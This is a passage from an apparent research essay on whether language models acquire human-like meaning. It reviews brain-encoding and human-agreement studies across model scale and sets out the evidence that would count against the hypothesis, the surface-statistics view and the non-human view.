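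The match between models and brain scans stops improving at around the same stage. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes a study of 34 checkpoints over 300 billion tokens, in which the match peaked between 2 and 8 billion tokens and then levelled off or declined. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) found that models with about 3 billion parameters matched brain activity as well as models with 7 to 14 billion. A plateau may mean only that little explainable activity remains, since the best models already account for nearly all of it in some datasets, but that wouldn't explain a decline. Larger models also have more activations, which give a fitted map more inputs. When *Vectors from Larger Language Models* (2025) controlled for this, larger models matched worse.

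Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, found the opposite trend in the words people choose. Given 512 unfinished sentences, Pythia models came closer in meaning to human completions as they grew from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, with the average squared distance falling from about 0.34 to 0.30. The trend also appeared in 64,000 responses to five new stories. A relation between prediction and human agreement, fitted only to Pythia, predicted the agreement of OLMo checkpoints and five other models fairly well, with a correlation of 0.76. The paper is a single-author preprint, and its measure favours good predictors because many people's combined guesses resemble the range of words that writers use. Anything that learns to predict writers should therefore also move towards those guesses.

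A better test than any of these would ask people and models what follows from short passages that require no special knowledge, and would measure similarity structure separately. Researchers would choose the best layer using half of the items and report results on the other half, with simple word vectors as a baseline and a second group of people as the ceiling. The main confound would remain, because model size, training time and loss change together. Even if agreement between models and people rose perfectly as loss fell, this would only be a correlation, so a model with very low loss and poor agreement would be more informative than the overall trend.

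### What would count against each view

There would be strong evidence against the hypothesis if a model's loss were within the stated margin but the model lacked the stated kind of meaning, provided that new probes, unseen judgements and interventions all failed to detect it. It would also count against the hypothesis if retraining restored a model's loss after that meaning had been removed, but only if the meaning stayed absent throughout. A counterexample found with a special penalty or unusual starting weights would not refute the mildest version, which is about ordinary training. Refuting that version would require ordinary base models whose loss is within the margin but whose agreement with people on common knowledge falls outside what the hypothesis requires.

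If a model lost track of the glass and the plate in stories balanced for their wording and couldn't recover, that would suggest surface statistics are insufficient. A large gap between networks trained on real text and networks trained on generated text with the same short-range statistics would strengthen the case. Someone who believes surface statistics are enough could reply that longer patterns of words would close the gap, but that reply is fair only if they say in advance how long the patterns may be.

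The non-human view is the hardest to refute because it makes the fewest definite predictions. It would be much less appealing if models that predict text far better than people continued to approach the human ceiling in their agreement with people on inferences and similarities, for theoretical concepts as well as everyday ones like dogs. It would be less appealing still if every attempt to push a model away from human categories raised its loss beyond the margin, including attempts from many different starting weights. Someone could still maintain that the model has undiscovered categories, but they would need to name an effect on its predictions that the human categories don't already explain.
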